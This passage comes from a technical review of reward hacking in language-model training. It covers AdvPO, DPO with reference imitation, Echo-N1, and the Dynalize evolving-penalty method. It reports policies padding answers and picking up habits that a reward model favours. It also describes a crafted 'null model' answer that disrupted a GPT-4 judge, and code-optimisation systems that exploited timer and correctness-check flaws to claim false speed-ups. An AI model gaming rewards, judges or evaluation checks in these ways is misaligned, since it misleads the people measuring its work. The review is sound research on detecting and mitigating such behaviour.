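Here g is the average features of the policy's answers minus those of the references, M summarises the features found in the preference data, and b sets how uncertain the weights are. The penalty is zero when the two averages are the same, and it grows fastest when they differ in features that the preference data rarely contain. Without references, g would be the average features of the policy's answers, so the penalty would apply even to a policy whose answers were just like the references.

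The team trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 and human labelers judged the results. The table gives AdvPO's win rate minus its loss rate.

| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +11.0 | +57.0 |
| PPO with the reference's score subtracted | +10.5 | +16.0 |
| AdvPO without references | +6.0 | +57.0 |

Adding references to the worst-case method made a large difference on summaries. The method's 16-point lead over PPO with subtraction on summaries is weaker evidence that the worst-case penalty helped. Judging from the percentages, there were about 100 test prompts for summaries and 200 for dialogue, so the standard error would be nearly 10 points for the summary lead and about 6 points for the 6-point dialogue lead. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller dialogue gains to references of uneven quality.

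They also tested for reward hacking directly, with a larger reward model standing in for human preferences. Under PPO, the score used for training kept rising while the larger model's score began to fall. AdvPO largely avoided this, and its policy stayed closer to the starting model.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reach a simpler method from almost the same objective. Instead of limiting the search to a fixed set R, they let the worst-case function be any candidate but charge it for fitting the labels badly. They also include a KL penalty. For a given reward function, the best policy's reward net of that penalty is β · log Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum that makes its probabilities add up to one. The reference's reward is β · ρ(y_ref) + β · log Z(x), with ρ the log-ratio used in DPO. Subtracting one from the other cancels Z and leaves −β ·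 ρ(y_ref). The training loss becomes

DPO loss + ηβ · average of −log π(y_ref|x)

where η sets the strength of the second term. That term is ordinary imitation of the reference. The worst-case argument has turned a response to beat into a response to imitate.

Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, a, b and c, and one label that ranks a above b. Any policy that never writes b minimizes DPO's loss, so the policy may still write c half the time, although c is the worst of the three and is not in the data. With a as the reference, the imitation term moves all the probability to a. In their main experiments, they used the preferred answers in the dataset as references, and the method did better than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. But imitation protects against this problem only if the references are good.

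### A later start to hacking in Echo-N1

Training on a fixed reward model has no such worst-case protection. To test whether a reference still helps, *Echo-N1* fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model, on preferences about empathetic dialogue. It then trained one policy on WorldPM's raw score and another on WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the policy's response beats a fixed, highly rated answer.

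With the raw score, hacking began after about 3,000 samples, when the reward rose sharply and the responses grew much longer. With the reference, the same thing happened after about 4,000 samples, and the reward rose more smoothly. The team traced the problem to the preference data, in which the winning answers were usually longer. This length error was specific to each answer, so using the reference delayed the hacking but did not prevent it.

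Even the delay in hacking may not be due to the comparison with a reference. The reward that used a reference was also bounded, while the raw score was not. The team reports hacking with WorldPM under both GRPO and DAPO. Both algorithms subtract the group's mean reward, so if the reference test used either one, subtracting the reference's score without the curve would have changed nothing. Isolating the reference's effect would require a third run that put the raw score through the same curve, centred on one constant for all prompts.

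A binary reward, based only on whether the response beat the reference, delayed hacking further. In the running example, it would give the better answer and the padded answer the same reward, despite the padded answer's extra points. But padding would still raise the reward whenever it made a losing response beat the reference.

Training with the team's own pairwise judge, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, produced steady reward growth and no sudden increase in response length. The judge chose correctly in both orders on 93.3% of held-out preference pairs, while WorldPM scored 98.0%, so better accuracy doesn't explain the result. The run with the judge also added a second reward for sounding human, so it doesn't show how much the pairwise comparison contributed.

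### Answers that fool a pairwise judge

A judge that reads both answers can detect a flaw that separate scoring misses, but it can also make its own errors. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* how large these errors can be. They submitted a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt, to three benchmarks judged by a 2023 version of GPT-4.

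Giving the judge a good reference answer for comparison did not prevent the null model from scoring highly. The null model won 76.9% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2, or 86.5% after correction for length, while the best verified model at the time had a corrected rate of 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, another pairwise benchmark, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the judge scores one answer at a time.

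Constant answers that contained only arguments for their own quality won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful answer disrupted the judge's reading of its instructions, so the judge misidentified the texts it was supposed to compare. Zheng and colleagues designed this answer to work in either position, so judging both orders would not have caught it. They improved it by repeatedly querying the judge on public prompts, and it also worked on benchmark prompts they hadn't used. Reinforcement learning also gives a policy repeated feedback from a judge, but the policy is much less likely to find such an unusual text by ordinary sampling.

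Those results are for a judge that is now three years old, and methods have since added defences against more ordinary biases. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) trains models for tasks such as role-playing. It randomly pairs the answers in a group and has the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts conflict, it drops both answers from the update. It gives the largest reward to the shortest winning answer.

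These measures reduce the gains from position and padding, but each covers only the bias it was designed for. An answer that fools the judge in both orders still wins, and if it is short, the length rule increases its reward. The length correction similarly raised the win rate of Zheng and colleagues' null model by almost ten points because its answer was short.

A reference response also doesn't correct judges' ordinary biases. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) still lists preferences for answers in certain positions and for long answers, as well as limited reliability on complex factual questions.

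### False speed-ups over a reference program

Code optimisation seems safer, because a clock replaces the judge. The usual reward is a speed-up ratio like SuperCoder's, which on a logarithmic scale is another subtraction:

log(speed-up) = log(reference's time) − log(new program's time)

A relative reward cancels measurement errors that affect both responses equally, but not errors that affect only one. For example, if a busy machine doubles the running times of both the reference program and the new one, their ratio doesn't change. But if the timer misses nine tenths of the new program's running time, the measured speed-up is ten times too large.

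In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system in which language models wrote programs for graphics processors. The company said these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard PyTorch code. Outside programmers soon found that some of the programs reported as fastest were wrong or slow. The company acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. The system used evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning, but its reward had the same weakness.

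CUDA-L1, a 2025 project that did use reinforcement learning, had a similar problem with its timer. It first reported an average speed-up of 17.7 times over the reference programs, and a later version of the paper reported 3.1 times. About a third of the programs in an early run exploited a gap in how the evaluation measured time. The team fixed the measurement, added a second model to look for suspicious programs, and limited the reward for extreme speed-ups.

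Only the corrected measurement removed this error. Limiting the reward reduces the gain from a false speed-up, just as PAR's curve reduces the gain from an inflated score. A checking model can catch other exploits but may miss new ones. A better reference program would not have helped, because the error was in the new program's result.

### Penalties written during training

The remaining option is to find the specific errors and subtract them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a method called Dynalize, which needs no reference response. The reward is

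r(x,y) − λ · (number of active penalties that apply to y)

with λ = 0.5. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 prompts, together with their scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour and can add one penalty to the list. It needs evidence of the habit on at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new response against the list. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

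Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing. They used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any error shared by all answers to a prompt, even in the runs without penalties. In the table, "late" means the average over checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
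|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward-model score kept rising while the benchmark score fell from its peak, the usual sign of reward hacking. With Dynalize, the benchmark score peaked higher and fell much less. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the main counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. But a different judge, Kimi K3, also scored Dynalize higher late in training, by a similar margin (4.05 against 3.59).

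Some of the habits would be hard to detect by comparing two answers to the same prompt. By the end of training on the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all stories contained the word "galactic". One such reply or story is harmless, and may be better than its reference. The problem is visible only across prompts, where Dynalize checks for it. The "Okay" habit still grew under Dynalize until a penalty explicitly targeted it.

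Dynalize can therefore respond to a habit only after it has appeared. Its effect also depends on the size of the penalty. In the running example, the padded answer scores six points higher than the better one, so a single penalty of 0.5 would not change the ranking. Checking every response adds computation, and the policy can learn to exploit the penalties themselves. Yang, Jiang and colleagues warn that every component added to a reward creates this kind of opportunity. The experiments didn't compare Dynalize with PAR or a pairwise judge, but a team could combine these methods.

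Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model. They used the discovered habits to build about 15,000 new preference pairs, added them to the original 30,000 and trained the reward model again. Its accuracy on the test set rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the new model also hacked it, mostly through different habits.

*Echo-N1* reports a similar result with judges that assess how human a reply sounds. One judge, given only the reply, recognised 90.6% of a set of machine-written replies that had fooled earlier judges. Another, also given the conversation, recognised only 31.3%. Yet training on the first judge led to severe reward hacking, with natural-sounding replies that ignored logical consistency, and the final model used the second judge instead.
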